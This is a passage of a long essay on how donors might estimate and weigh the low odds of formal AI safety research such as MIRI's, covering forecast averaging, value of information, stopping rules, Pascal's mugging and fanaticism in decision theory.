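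Shulman looked for an error shared across one person's views. Yudkowsky's estimate depended on many separate questions, and Shulman noticed that on nearly all of them, Yudkowsky's answer made his own work matter more than other people's answers did. Other people's answers tended to point in different directions. Shulman admitted that someone could accuse him, Christiano and the surveyed AI experts of the opposite bias, towards whatever sounded normal and respectable. He still doubted that the answers to so many independent questions would all happen to point the same way.

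### Whether insiders' optimism sets a minimum

Dewey gave weight to MIRI's confidence even where its reasons didn't persuade him. He thought its researchers were careful and dedicated, and had a good record of thinking about the dangers of AI. He wrote that it would be wrong to assign as little as a 1% chance to their views being closer to the truth than his, so their optimism raised the lowest credence he was willing to give HRAD.

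Suppose a donor's own reasoning gives HRAD a 1% chance of success, insiders say 30%, and the donor sees a one-in-ten chance that the insiders are closer to the truth. If they are, the right figure is above the midpoint of 15.5%. The donor should therefore raise the estimate from 1% to at least 0.1 × 15.5%, or about 1.6%, even assuming HRAD has no chance if the donor is closer.

This works only if the one-in-ten estimate is right. Capable people with confident plans are common, and most of Dai's philosophers who were sure of an answer were capable too. Shulman said he wouldn't believe similar claims even from John von Neumann, one of the great mathematicians of the last century, if von Neumann couldn't bring his peers to within a factor of ten of his estimate. If the people who join a programme would be optimistic whether or not it was promising, their optimism has a likelihood ratio near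 1 and should hardly raise the one-in-ten estimate.

I find Dewey's argument reasonable as a guard against dismissing a programme after an hour's reading, but weak support for any particular figure.

The minimum depended on the optimism of insiders who have since become pessimistic about alignment research themselves, so it no longer holds.

### Track records

A donor could give more weight to people who have forecast well. In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, Yudkowsky said he got all eight questions right on a reasoning quiz from 80,000 Hours, and nine out of ten on a test where he was supposed to be 90% sure. Shulman predicted that if other people with similar ability and knowledge of machine learning took the quiz, the top scorers' estimates of MIRI's chance of success would be much closer to his own than to Yudkowsky's. Nobody appears to have checked. Shulman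 also brought up Yudkowsky's old project to build an AI before the nanotechnology wars that were supposed to come by 2015.

Recent errors in forecasting AI have mostly been underestimates of progress. According to Muehlhauser, Ng seemed to think in November 2012 that human-level AI was almost certainly a century or more away. Six months later, after working with Google's computers, he was talking about decades. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, forecasters with good track records gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. In 2026 the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

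It isn't obvious which way a donor should correct for this. Faster progress leaves the invented programme less time, but it also makes proofs easier to produce. Skill at predicting test scores also may not carry over to predicting whether a theory of agents exists, and nobody has a track record on that question.

### Two ways to average

Suppose the donor consults two advisers about the whole invented programme, all four steps included. An optimist says 10%. A sceptic says one in a million, the figure a critic once suggested for MIRI. With the donor's own 0.26%, the ordinary average is

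(0.10 + 0.0026 + 0.000001) / 3 ≈ 0.034, or 3.4%

The geometric mean of the odds is much lower:

(0.111 × 0.00261 × 0.000001)^(1/3) ≈ 0.00066, or about 0.07%

The results differ by a factor of about 50. In odds, changing the rule shifts the estimate as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 53. The hard lemma that the programme's mathematicians proved had a ratio of 2, so it would take nearly six independent lemmas like it to shift the estimate as far.

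The ordinary average depends almost entirely on the optimist. If the sceptic said one in a billion instead, the average would still be 3.4%, while the geometric mean would fall to about 0.007%. If the optimist said 20%, the ordinary average would nearly double, to 6.8%, but the geometric mean would rise only to 0.09%.

The ordinary average is right if the donor thinks that one of the three has the correct picture of the problem and can't tell which. There is then a one-in-three chance that the programme's prospects are 10%, which alone contributes 3.3 percentage points to the average. Equal weights are right only if the donor believes that the optimist is as likely to be right as either of the others, and later evidence should change the weights as well as the three estimates. If the weights stay fixed, the answer depends on whether the donor averages before or after updating. If all three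 people double their odds after a new result, the average of their new estimates is 6.2%, but doubling the odds of the old average gives 6.6%.

The geometric mean suits a different situation, in which all three people have seen the same evidence and each has misjudged its strength by some random factor. An estimate ten times too high then cancels one ten times too low. The geometric mean also gives the same answer whether people update on new evidence before or after averaging. But anyone can drag the result down by naming a tiny number, and a single zero makes the combined estimate zero. On LessWrong, one reader, asked for the odds of Friendly AI, answered "exactly ZERO".

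Neither rule is right when people have different evidence. Suppose two advisers both start at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and each learns of a separate encouraging result with a likelihood ratio of 2. Each now says 18%, so either kind of average is also 18%. Someone who knew both results would have odds of 4 to 9, or 31%. The advisers would do better to exchange evidence than to have the donor average their conclusions.

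Before choosing a rule, the donor should find out what the optimist and the sceptic meant. The optimist's 10% may be only the chance that the programme solves its technical problems. If so, multiplying it by the donor's current figures for the other three steps gives 0.10 × 1/7 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.14%. If the sceptic has a real argument, such as a reason to think that no guarantee is possible, the donor should keep the sceptic's figure. If the figure is like the one in a million for MIRI, which was never a considered estimate, the donor can leave it out. The two remaining estimates would then be 0.14% and 0.26%. Their ordinary average is 0.20% and their geometric mean is 0.19%, so the choice of rule makes little difference.

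## Deciding whether low odds are worth the effort

Whether a 0.26% chance of averting a catastrophe justifies spending $100 million depends mostly on what else the money could do.

### What the next dollar adds

A donor should compare how much extra effort on the programme would raise the chance of a good outcome with how much the same effort would raise it elsewhere. Suppose the $100 million could instead fund a campaign for an international agreement on AI, and the campaign would add 0.5 percentage points (another invented figure) to the chance of averting a catastrophe. The campaign would then be the better choice, although it too would almost certainly fail. If the best alternative added only 0.1 points, the donor should fund the mathematics, even though the programme's own odds would be the same as before.

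The average return can mislead someone who funds only part of a programme. In the box model, the first $1 million spent on the invented programme adds 0.22 percentage points to the chance of solving its technical problems, and the hundredth $1 million adds about 0.05. A small donor who gives after others have pledged $99 million should use the lower figure.

People in the 2013 thread often argued as if MIRI needed around a 10% chance of success to deserve support. Shulman thought it needed far less. World output was then about $80 trillion a year, and he put the world's wealth, including the value of people's skills, in the quadrillions of dollars. A 10% chance of saving all that would be worth trillions. In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* he also compared this with what people already paid to reduce such risks, citing tens of billions of dollars spent on nuclear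 and biological risks and more than $100 million on asteroids, where the chance of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs is about 1 in 100 million per year.

If $100 million removed the asteroid risk completely for a century, it bought a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. At the same rate, a 10% reduction would be worth $10 trillion, and the hypothetical programme's 0.26% reduction would be worth $260 billion, or 2,600 times its cost. Shulman added that many worthwhile efforts will probably make no difference. For example, most laboratories working on a malaria vaccine won't invent one, and most political activists never swing an election.

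His comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks 0.26% is too low to take seriously. But governments may have paid too much for asteroid tracking, which also finds smaller asteroids. The threshold is also so low that almost any serious programme passes it. If the world is worth a quadrillion dollars, a $100 million programme breaks even at a chance of one in ten million, and people disagree about whether expected value is a sound guide at chances that small. A donor also can't use the threshold to choose between the mathematics and the campaign, since both pass it.

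### A formula for value per dollar

Cotton-Barratt used the box model to derive a quick estimate of the value of an extra dollar of research on problems whose solutions bring benefits every year once found.

Suppose people spend R dollars a year on the problem, and having the solution a year sooner is worth B dollars. An extra R dollars pays for a year's work, so an extra dollar brings the solution forward by 1/R of a year, which is worth B/R. If spending grows by a fraction f each year, it reaches R(1 + f)^n in year n. A dollar spent now then brings a solution due in year n forward by only 1/(R(1 + f)^n) of a year, which is worth B/(R(1 + f)^n).

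The next quantity needed is the chance of a solution in each year. With steady growth, total effort takes ln(y/z)/ln(1 + f) years to rise from z, the effort so far, to y, the upper limit of the box. The model spreads the probability p evenly over those years. For small f, that comes to about pf/ln(y/z) a year. Multiplying by the value of the dollar in each year and adding up gives

pf/ln(y/z) × B/R × (1 + 1/(1 + f) + 1/(1 + f)² + …) ≈ pf/ln(y/z) × B/R × 1/f

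The growth rate cancels, which leaves

value per dollar ≈ pB / (R ln(y/z))

Cotton-Barratt tried this on nuclear fusion. He guessed that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that having fusion power would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is an even chance of success by the time people have spent 100 times as much as they have so far. The value per dollar is then

0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × 4.6) ≈ $22

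He thought this suggested that society may be spending much too little on fusion, and that a more careful calculation might be worthwhile. The formula assumes that other funders don't react to the extra dollar and that the solution arrives all at once. He thought his modelling assumptions usually introduced an error of no more than a factor of two or three, which would leave 22 well above 1, but errors in the guessed inputs could be larger.

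A safety guarantee is different, because having it a year sooner matters only if somebody would have built a dangerous AI during that year. B is therefore the value of averting the catastrophe, multiplied by the chance that the deadline falls in that year and by the chances that the guarantee fits, that developers use it and that it averts a catastrophe. Neglect still matters to a donor under this formula. If people spend a tenth as much on one of two otherwise identical problems, a dollar is worth ten times as much there.

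### When the alternatives look catastrophic

Yudkowsky told Furcas that anyone who expected almost certain doom should be donating to MIRI while frantically looking for a way out. Furcas asked why, since MIRI would almost certainly fail as well.

A bleak outlook enters the programme's estimate at the last step, the chance that the guarantee averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. If the donor comes to believe that developers who use the guarantee would almost certainly have caused a catastrophe without it, that step might rise from 0.2 to 0.9. The whole programme's chance becomes

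2/11 × 1/7 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.012

The total has risen from 0.26% to 1.2%, even though the mathematics is as hard as before and the guarantee is no more likely to fit the AI that people build. A supporter who says the programme *has* to work because everything else will fail has given a reason to value success more, but this doesn't make success more likely.

The same outlook also raises the value of the rival campaign. If its 0.5 points also assumed a 0.2 chance that success would avert a catastrophe, they become 2.25 points, and the campaign is still worth more. Expecting disaster is therefore a reason to spend money on AI safety instead of malaria, but not a reason to choose mathematics over other ways of making AI safe. Bad news specifically about those other ways would be a reason to choose mathematics, for instance if governments had just rejected any agreement.

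Some reasons for pessimism also lower the programme's own chances. Suppose the donor became more pessimistic because advanced AI is arriving sooner than expected. The programme may then have time to spend only a third of its money, which roughly halves its chance of solving its problems and brings the total back to about 0.6%.

### Research that makes things worse

Wei Dai pointed out that a small chance of an enormous benefit justifies MIRI's work only if the work does no harm. He thought the mathematics could help other people build dangerous AI sooner, or MIRI could eventually build it by mistake. He expected that researchers would have to get most of the way to general AI before they could start on many of the problems of making it friendly, and that those problems would then take a long time. Meanwhile, somebody could steal or leak their results. Just gathering 10 to 50 of the world's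 best people for such a project might make competitors hurry.

A small chance of harm matters a lot when the chance of success is also small. If the invented programme had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that wouldn't otherwise have happened, its net contribution would fall from 0.26% to 0.16%. At 0.3%, its net contribution would be negative, and the donor would do better to pay to stop it than to fund it.

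Yudkowsky was unconvinced that the work could reasonably do more harm than good. He thought researchers should mostly not publish results that shorten the time to advanced AI, and that no planet was likely to survive without something like MIRI. Dai answered that every researcher working on general AI is equally unconvinced that their own work is dangerous, so Yudkowsky's confidence was little evidence that the work was safe. Yudkowsky replied that good deeds that backfire completely make the news because they are rare. He accepted that research on general AI could be a strange exception, though it had taken him years to acknowledge this.

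Dai's worry applies to some formal work more than to other work. He objected to MIRI's choice of decision theory and logical uncertainty because he thought they would speed up AI. He wanted people to study ethics, consciousness and how to do philosophy well, which he thought wouldn't. There is little sign so far that developers used MIRI's theories to build today's large networks, so the harm he feared from them has probably been small. But a theory that developers can't use won't help them make AI safe either, and one that describes their systems well enough to prove things about them might also help developers make those systems more powerful. So a donor who raises their estimate of the chance that a guarantee will fit real systems should usually raise their estimate of the chance of harm too. Proofs about ordinary hardware or operating systems seem much less dangerous in this respect.

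### The hardest part now, or more people later

Yudkowsky defended his preference for attacking the hardest part of the problem directly by imagining an argument with Shulman after MIRI had succeeded. Shulman would say that MIRI had used an approach nobody was discussing in 2013, and that he had been right to doubt the original one. Yudkowsky would reply that he had found the successful approach only because he had kept working on the problem.

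Shulman's case for waiting was that resources grow. GiveWell had gained influence much faster than the groups working on existential risk (the risk of losing humanity or its whole future), even though it worked on global health, and it was now investigating global catastrophes. A donor could help that movement grow, or invest the money until better projects appeared. But he acknowledged that as GiveWell grew, each extra dollar did less to speed its growth, so he no longer thought giving to its recommended charities for that purpose was competitive.

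Cotton-Barratt's model covers the case where a problem's only funder chooses between paying for research now and waiting a year. A dollar of research now is worth kB/z, where B is the yearly benefit of a solution, z is total spending, and k is p/ln(y/z). A dollar saved for a year earns interest i, so the funder should keep paying for research until kB/z falls to i. At 3% interest and with k at 1/15, that happens when total spending reaches about twice the yearly benefit.

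For AI safety, the donor must also consider that the money may come too late. If there is a 10% chance that dangerous AI arrives during the year, and a fund is worthless afterwards, $100 invested at 3% has an expected value of 0.9 × $103, or about $93. Waiting makes sense only if the donor expects to find a noticeably better use for the money.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, examined this problem for AI arriving "soon", within 20 years, or "later", in the 50 years after that. Work aimed at an early arrival helps only if AI does arrive early, but fewer people will have had time to do it. He collected estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. Their median guesses were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that present work on the early problem would be 1.5 times as relevant, and that the late problem would receive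 ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

so an extra unit of work on the early problem was worth about three times as much. A second model assumed that work done today attracts more work tomorrow, and it made the late problem about one and a half times as valuable. The individual guesses varied enormously. Taking the lowest guess for each factor in the first model gives a ratio of about 0.12, and taking the highest gives about 150.

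Advanced AI now looks much more likely to arrive early than it did in 2015, which strengthens the case for direct work that can be ready soon. This doesn't automatically strengthen the case for a formal programme, because in the model any level of effort might produce a solution. If the mathematics needs thirty years of groundwork and AI arrives early, extra money over the next ten years is worth little, however few people are working on it.

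In 2013 Muehlhauser held a view between Yudkowsky's and Shulman's. He guessed that the best ways to reduce AI risk at the time were building a movement and learning more, and he defended MIRI's mathematics partly as a means to both. He said that very able people were more interested in mathematics than in strategy, that some of them later moved on to strategy, and that many lost interest if they had no technical problems to work on. Attempting the mathematics also showed how hard it was. A commenter found these reasons sound, but asked whether he had noticed the warning sign of finding new reasons for something he had already decided to do. Muehlhauser replied that these reasons were much like the ones that had originally changed his mind.

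### "Death with Dignity"

By 2022 Yudkowsky thought that humanity was almost certain not to survive. On 1 April he announced in a post that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". This was partly a joke, but he meant most of the argument. People find it hard to keep working when doubling the chance of survival only takes it, as he put it, from 0% to 0%. He suggested that they measure their work by how much it raises the log odds of survival, so that doubling the odds always counts the same, however low they are. He called that increase dignity.

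The idea rests on what he called the logistic success curve. If L is the log odds of survival, the probability is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−L))

Plotted against log odds, probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. Its slope is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 50% and 0.0099 when P is 1%. The same small increase in log odds therefore adds about 25 times as much probability at 50% as at 1%. For example, multiplying the odds by 1.01 raises a probability of 50% to 50.25%, but raises a probability of 1% to only 1.01%.

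If a donor has a single estimate of humanity's chance of survival, the project that raises the log odds most also raises the probability most. Suppose instead that the donor thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. One project would double the odds in the 1% case, and a second would raise the odds by a tenth in the 50% case. Neither would have any effect in the other case. The first project raises the average log odds much more, but it adds only 0.98 percentage points to the probability in the 1% case, or 0.49 on average. The second adds 2.38 points in the 50% case, or 1.19 on average, so a donor who wants people to survive should choose the second.

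A formal programme looks more like the first project if its supporters are right about why it is needed. They expect a proof to matter most when the problem is too hard for anything less rigorous to work, which is also when humanity's chances are worst to begin with. This doesn't rule the programme out, but the donor should consider all the cases, not only those it was designed for.

Yudkowsky warned against a related mistake. People consider an unpleasant possibility, reason that everyone is doomed if it is true, and carry on as though it were false. They then do the same with the next one. If three such assumptions are independent and each has a one-in-five chance of being right, a plan that depends on all three has at most a 1-in-125 chance of working. The donor with two possible starting points avoids this by multiplying each project's benefit by the probability of the case in which it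 helps.

Some readers shared his aim but found the slogan depressing. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply from 2022, recommends thinking like a card player who is losing badly. The player works out which cards could still win the game and plays as if one of them will come. The reply argues that any plan for surviving AI will probably need several unlikely things to go right, and that it is reasonable to work on one of them without knowing that the others will happen. This applies to the invented programme, which can succeed only if developers also build the right kind of AI and use the guarantee.

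Commenters objected that card players know which cards are in the deck. Someone who believes their own plan is the last hope may take risks that ruin chances they never noticed. One commenter argued that it is much easier to think of a plan that does great damage than one that solves the problem. This gives donors another reason to subtract a desperate plan's possible harm from its possible benefit before funding it.

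### Portfolios, pilots and stopping rules

Low odds can justify spending part of a budget without justifying all of it. Suppose the donor has $200 million. In the box model, doubling the invented programme's funds would raise its chance of solving its problems from 10% to 14%. Funding a separate programme with the same prospects but different methods would instead give a 19% chance that at least one succeeds, assuming their chances are independent. If both would fail for the same reason, such as the lack of an adequate model of the physical world, the second programme would add much less.

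Dewey weighed similar considerations in 2017, after giving a mature HRAD about a 10% chance of helping significantly. He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's spending on technical AI safety to come from bringing more people into the field, and HRAD had attracted few AI researchers. But other funders and researchers were likely to neglect it, so Open Philanthropy's support could make a difference if HRAD turned out to matter. MIRI could also use more money immediately. Dewey wanted Open Philanthropy to support enough HRAD to keep gathering evidence about whether it would apply to advanced AI, and to give other researchers a chance to come across it. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for that, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth.

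His conclusion depends on the value of information, which can justify a small study even when the full programme is a bad buy. The invented programme adds 0.26 points and the campaign 0.5, so without more information the donor should choose the campaign. Now suppose a study could reveal whether the guarantee will fit the AI that people build. There is a one-in-seven chance that it will, in which case the programme would add 2/11 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1.8 points, and the donor should fund it. Otherwise the donor should fund the campaign. The expected gain is

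1/7 × 1.82 + 6/7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.69 points

This is 0.19 points better than choosing the campaign now. At the campaign's rate of 0.5 points per $100 million, a perfect study would be worth up to about $38 million. A real study would be worth less, because it could be wrong and would take time.

Information is useful only if it can change what the donor does. A donor can set a stopping rule by deciding in advance which results would end the funding. In 2016 Open Philanthropy said there was a strong chance it would renew its $500,000 grant to MIRI the following year, but that it was unlikely to keep renewing for more than two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research. The next year it made a larger grant, meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It gave two reasons: the enthusiastic review of logical induction, and the several other grants it had since made in the field, which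 made it worry less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy* complains that the larger grant had a very brief explanation and rested on one anonymous reviewer. The grant was more than double what the European Research Council gives researchers starting out, and no peer-reviewed journal had published the logical induction paper in the two years since the post's author first saw it. The criticism is partly fair, because Open Philanthropy hadn't said how strong the case had to be, so a single review was enough for it to say it had found a stronger one. But it said it wouldn't normally make a comparable grant on the basis of one such review, and the new grant still had an end date.

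The donor to the invented programme can set a more exact rule. With the other figures unchanged, the programme would match the campaign's 0.5 points if its chance of fitting rose to about 28%, twice its present level. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 would raise it that far. The donor might pay for a pilot, write down what would count as such evidence, and move the rest of the money to the campaign if none appears by a fixed date. Money already spent on the pilot shouldn't affect that decision.

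Researchers can also decide on their own to stop. *MIRI 2020 updates and strategy* reports that MIRI's funding was good when it gave up its 2017 project as its main effort, and that it would hold no fundraiser that winter. According to MIRI, its research leaders began looking for more promising paths. A donor who pays for a team's general costs rather than one project lets the team make this kind of switch without asking for new money, but the donor must then trust the team to notice when its own work is failing.

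### If AI development slows down

The proposals in 2026 to slow or halt AI development could change the value of slow research, which would benefit from more time. Yudkowsky and Soares have called for a global ban on advanced AI. MIRI seeks an international halt until humanity understands smarter-than-human AI far better and can keep it out of malicious or careless hands.

Suppose a slowdown gave formal researchers twenty years instead of ten. With Davidson's method and a starting probability based on the higher rate for famous conjectures, their chance of solving the problems would rise from 9% to 16%. Governments that had agreed to a halt might also require a proof before development resumed, which would make developers more likely to use a guarantee. But people would also have longer to find other ways of making AI safe, so safety would be less likely to depend on a guarantee.

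A proposed slowdown helps the research only in proportion to its chance of being adopted. A one-in-ten chance of getting the extra ten years raises the chance of solving the problems by less than one percentage point. Donors should value slow research considerably more if they expect the slowdown to happen, but merely hoping for it should hardly change their estimate.

Soares and Yudkowsky don't think time alone would be enough. In a footnote that a commenter quotes under MIRI's announcement, they say humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability. They would use the time to make people smarter, perhaps by uploading human minds to computers, then let those people work on alignment. Other commenters thought this was many decades away, or that an uploaded mind with superhuman abilities could destroy humanity by accident.

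One commenter argued that if a pause is likely to be short or fragile, people should build up research on uploading before it begins, so that trained researchers are ready to use the time. If the pause lasted indefinitely, they could start from nothing after it began. The same reasoning applies to formal safety research, because nobody can train a generation of mathematicians in the first months of a pause. Another commenter feared that MIRI's new emphasis on policy would achieve little politically and put people off technical work. If so, fewer people could be ready to use a pause when it came.

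## Very small probabilities and very weak evidence

The donor compared the mathematics with the campaign by multiplying each one's probability of success by the value of that success. Some philosophers doubt this method when the probability is extremely small, and some charity evaluators doubt it when the evidence is very weak. The evaluators' doubt applies to any estimate of a formal approach's chance of success, because nothing like it has been tried. The philosophers' doubt also applies if the estimate is something like one in a million.

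### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and tries to talk the mathematician Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. Pascal values every extra happy day equally, however many he already has, and the money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger says he has magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has them and will use them to keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, so Pascal's expected gain in days is

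1,000 quadrillion / 10 quadrillion − 1 = 99

Pascal hands over the wallet. If he had named a smaller probability, the mugger could have made up for it by promising more. As long as value has no upper limit, a large enough payoff makes up for any probability above zero.

One reply is that the probability should depend on the size of the promise. Bostrom's Pascal gives a 1-in-1,000 chance that the mugger would bring him 100 livres, but a much lower chance that he would bring 20,000. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points out that the mugger doesn't object to this. If the chance Pascal assigns falls faster than the promise grows, bigger promises make the offer worse.

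Yudkowsky named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), and his much larger numbers make this reply harder to defend. A common rule for setting priors halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit needed to describe it, so a 20-bit hypothesis starts at about one in a million. But a short description can name an enormous number. A googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros, and a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol of zeros. A mugger can promise in one sentence to save a googolplex of lives, and the penalty for the length of that description is far too small to offset the number of lives.

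In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger asks for a pint without claiming magical powers. He relies on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and on the tiny but realistic chance that an everyday action will affect it. A charity's appeal for money to protect the long-term future can sound much like his argument.

### Why the probability had to be "medium"

Yudkowsky didn't want anyone to support his work because of a small chance of a huge payoff. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse* (2013), he rejected building a life around a 1-in-10,000 chance of such a payoff, because he thought these plans almost never work out. In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, Furcas said that if nobody may multiply the benefit of Friendly AI by a low probability of success, there seemed to be no reason to donate to MIRI. Yudkowsky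 therefore needed the probability not to be low. Wei Dai thought it was fine to multiply a large benefit by a small probability.

Yudkowsky had a general reason to expect medium probabilities. Several technologies, including AI, may soon determine humanity's future. If one project has only a tiny chance of affecting the outcome, he expected that some other project would have a larger chance and should get the money instead. This is a good reason to look for a better project, but it doesn't show that one exists or that it involves mathematics.

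Yudkowsky also thought that people invent small numbers to avoid acting. When the physicist Leo Szilard worried that uranium might sustain a chain reaction, Enrico Fermi called it a remote possibility, by which he meant 10%. Isidor Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if people may die of it. Yudkowsky thought known physics gave no reason for a figure as low as 10%, and he suspected that if Fermi had foreseen Rabi's answer, he would have said 1%, or one in 10,000. Supporters have the opposite motive if they want the work to continue and believe that only medium probabilities count, because they then have a reason to call its chance medium.

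Yudkowsky applied his rule to whole plans, not to each contribution. Someone who gives $1,000 of the invented programme's $100 million contributes, on average, 1/100,000 of its 0.26% chance, or about 1 in 38 million. He wouldn't call that gift Pascalian if the plan it supports has a serious chance. But in a comment below the post, he said he was usually fine with ignoring a one-off probability of 0.1% and would be uncomfortable building his life around one of 10%. The programme's 0.26% is much closer to 0.1%.

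### A penalty on unusual influence

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a different way to resist the mugger. Only a few of any N people can each decide the fate of all N, so a person should begin with a probability of roughly 1/N of being one of them. The expected number of lives saved is then about N × 1/N, or 1, so the mugger gains nothing by promising more.

Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) tests this penalty. A mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives for $5, and the victim refuses, putting the chance at one in a googolplex. The mugger then opens a gap in the sky. The victim still refuses, because no evidence a human brain could take in has a likelihood ratio anywhere near a googolplex. Later the victim also rejects a colleague's well-confirmed theory of dark energy, because it implies that our descendants could create a googolplex of people. That would give people alive today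 an amount of influence that the penalty makes too improbable to accept.

At the scale of the known universe, ordinary evidence can overcome the penalty. Yudkowsky supposes that the galaxies within reach could support about 10^80 centuries of life, and that about 10^11 people have lived so far. He puts the prior probability of being among the few who decide the fate of all the rest at about 10^−68. Overcoming that takes a likelihood ratio of 10^68, or about 226 bits of evidence. He argues that looking around a room provides enough, because hardly any of those later lives would include the experience of living on Earth so early. Being one of perhaps 10,000 people who contribute substantially to saving the future is less probable by a further factor of 10 million, which is small by comparison.

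The penalty therefore gives no reason to dismiss AI safety as too important to be true. It also doesn't support any particular programme, because the room would look the same whether or not anyone could prove a safety guarantee.

Yudkowsky had doubts about his own reasoning. Under Hanson's penalty, a victim who sees the sky open might raise the probability by a factor of a billion and hand over the $5 while still almost certain that the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky found this "a bit suspicious", because in the victim's place he would conclude that his original probability had been wrong. He called the problem wide open. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness?* defends penalties on large effects, but concedes that people who use them may still take some long shots.

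### Three ways out

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show that the problem arises without any dispute about a mugger's honesty. For example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each looks worth accepting. After 50,000 exchanges, her ticket gives 10^50,000 years with a probability below 10^−21, and she dies that night.

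She could accept every exchange, which Beckstead and Thomas call *recklessness* and others call fanaticism. She would then give up a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death.

She could stop accepting these trades at some point, which they call *timidity*. She would then turn down ten times as many years to avoid a 0.1% fall in the probability, and she would still refuse the same fall for a trillion times as many.

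Or she could give up *transitivity*, the rule that if one option beats a second and the second beats a third, the first must also beat the third. She can then say that every exchange was an improvement and that the last ticket is worse than the first. But she would then pay the devil to swap the last ticket for the first, make the same 50,000 exchanges, and pay again.

Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, accepts the first option. He considers a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund speculative physics research that has a tiny chance of creating astronomically many blissful lives. Wilkinson argues for preferring the research because the alternatives have less plausible implications. For example, someone could avoid this conclusion by putting an upper limit on the total value of all lives, past ones included. But the value a new life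 adds would then depend on how close the world already is to that limit, so the donor's choice could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

Beckstead and Thomas describe another problem with an upper limit. Suppose the value of 10 billion happy years is very close to the limit. One bet on a coin gives those years for heads and an hour of misery for tails. Another gives 10^80 happy years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. Someone who accepts the limit should choose the first bet to avoid the extra second of misery.

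Recklessness causes problems even without a devil. The St Petersburg gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite and the gamble is better than any prize it can give. Whatever someone wins, they would rather exchange it for another go, even though the second gamble is no better than the first. Reckless people also prefer even a tiny chance of an infinite reward to any certain finite good. Beckstead and Thomas do not say which option is right.

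### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends a form of timidity, arguing that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, because those who maximise expected utility can needlessly end up "poor and on death's door". Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested the idea in a letter of 1714. The French naturalist Buffon later proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a risk such men ignore. Monton's own threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

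With Buffon's threshold, the dying woman would accept 9,205 exchanges and refuse the next. By then she would have a 99.99% chance of dying that night. With Monton's threshold, she would accept more than 35,000. A threshold low enough to allow sensible long shots also allows some that look foolish.

In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) objects that the results depend on how people divide up the possibilities. Suppose a guarantee could avert a catastrophe in any of 100 ways, each with a chance of 1 in 40,000, for a total of 0.25%. A donor who applies Buffon's threshold to each way separately ignores them all, even though the total is above the threshold. The same thing happens with contributions. If 100,000 people who could each give $1,000 to the invented programme all ignore their 1-in-38-million chance of making the difference, nobody funds it, even if they would all have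 voted to pay for it together.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a more careful version, which ignores the outcomes at the best and worst ends of the range except to break ties. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure of this kind leads either to verdicts much like the fanatical ones or to circular preferences.

### Where formal approaches fall

These problems affect a donor only if the chance of success is tiny. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* compares such chances with the chance that one vote decides an election. One estimate puts that chance at between 1/N and 10/N for N voters, depending on how close the election is. If everyone should ignore one-in-a-million chances, then it makes no sense to vote in a large election for the good of the whole population.

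| Event or threshold | Chance |
|---|---|
| The invented programme averts a catastrophe | 0.26%, or 1 in 385 |
| An American home has a fire in a given year (rough figure) | 1 in 400 |
| Buffon's threshold | 1 in 10,000 |
| One vote decides an election with 10 million voters | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| A $1,000 gift to the programme makes the difference | 1 in 38 million |
| The programme averts a catastrophe, if its chance of solving its problems is one in a million | 1 in 70 million |
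| An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits in a given year | 1 in 100 million |
| Monton's threshold | 1 in 2 quadrillion |
| Bostrom's mugger keeps his promise | 1 in 10 quadrillion |

The programme's 0.26% chance of success is about the same as the chance that a homeowner will need fire insurance this year. But if a donor accepts the one-in-a-million chance that a critic suggested for MIRI's mathematics, multiplying it by the probabilities of the programme's other three steps gives 1 in 70 million, which is below Buffon's threshold but far above Monton's.

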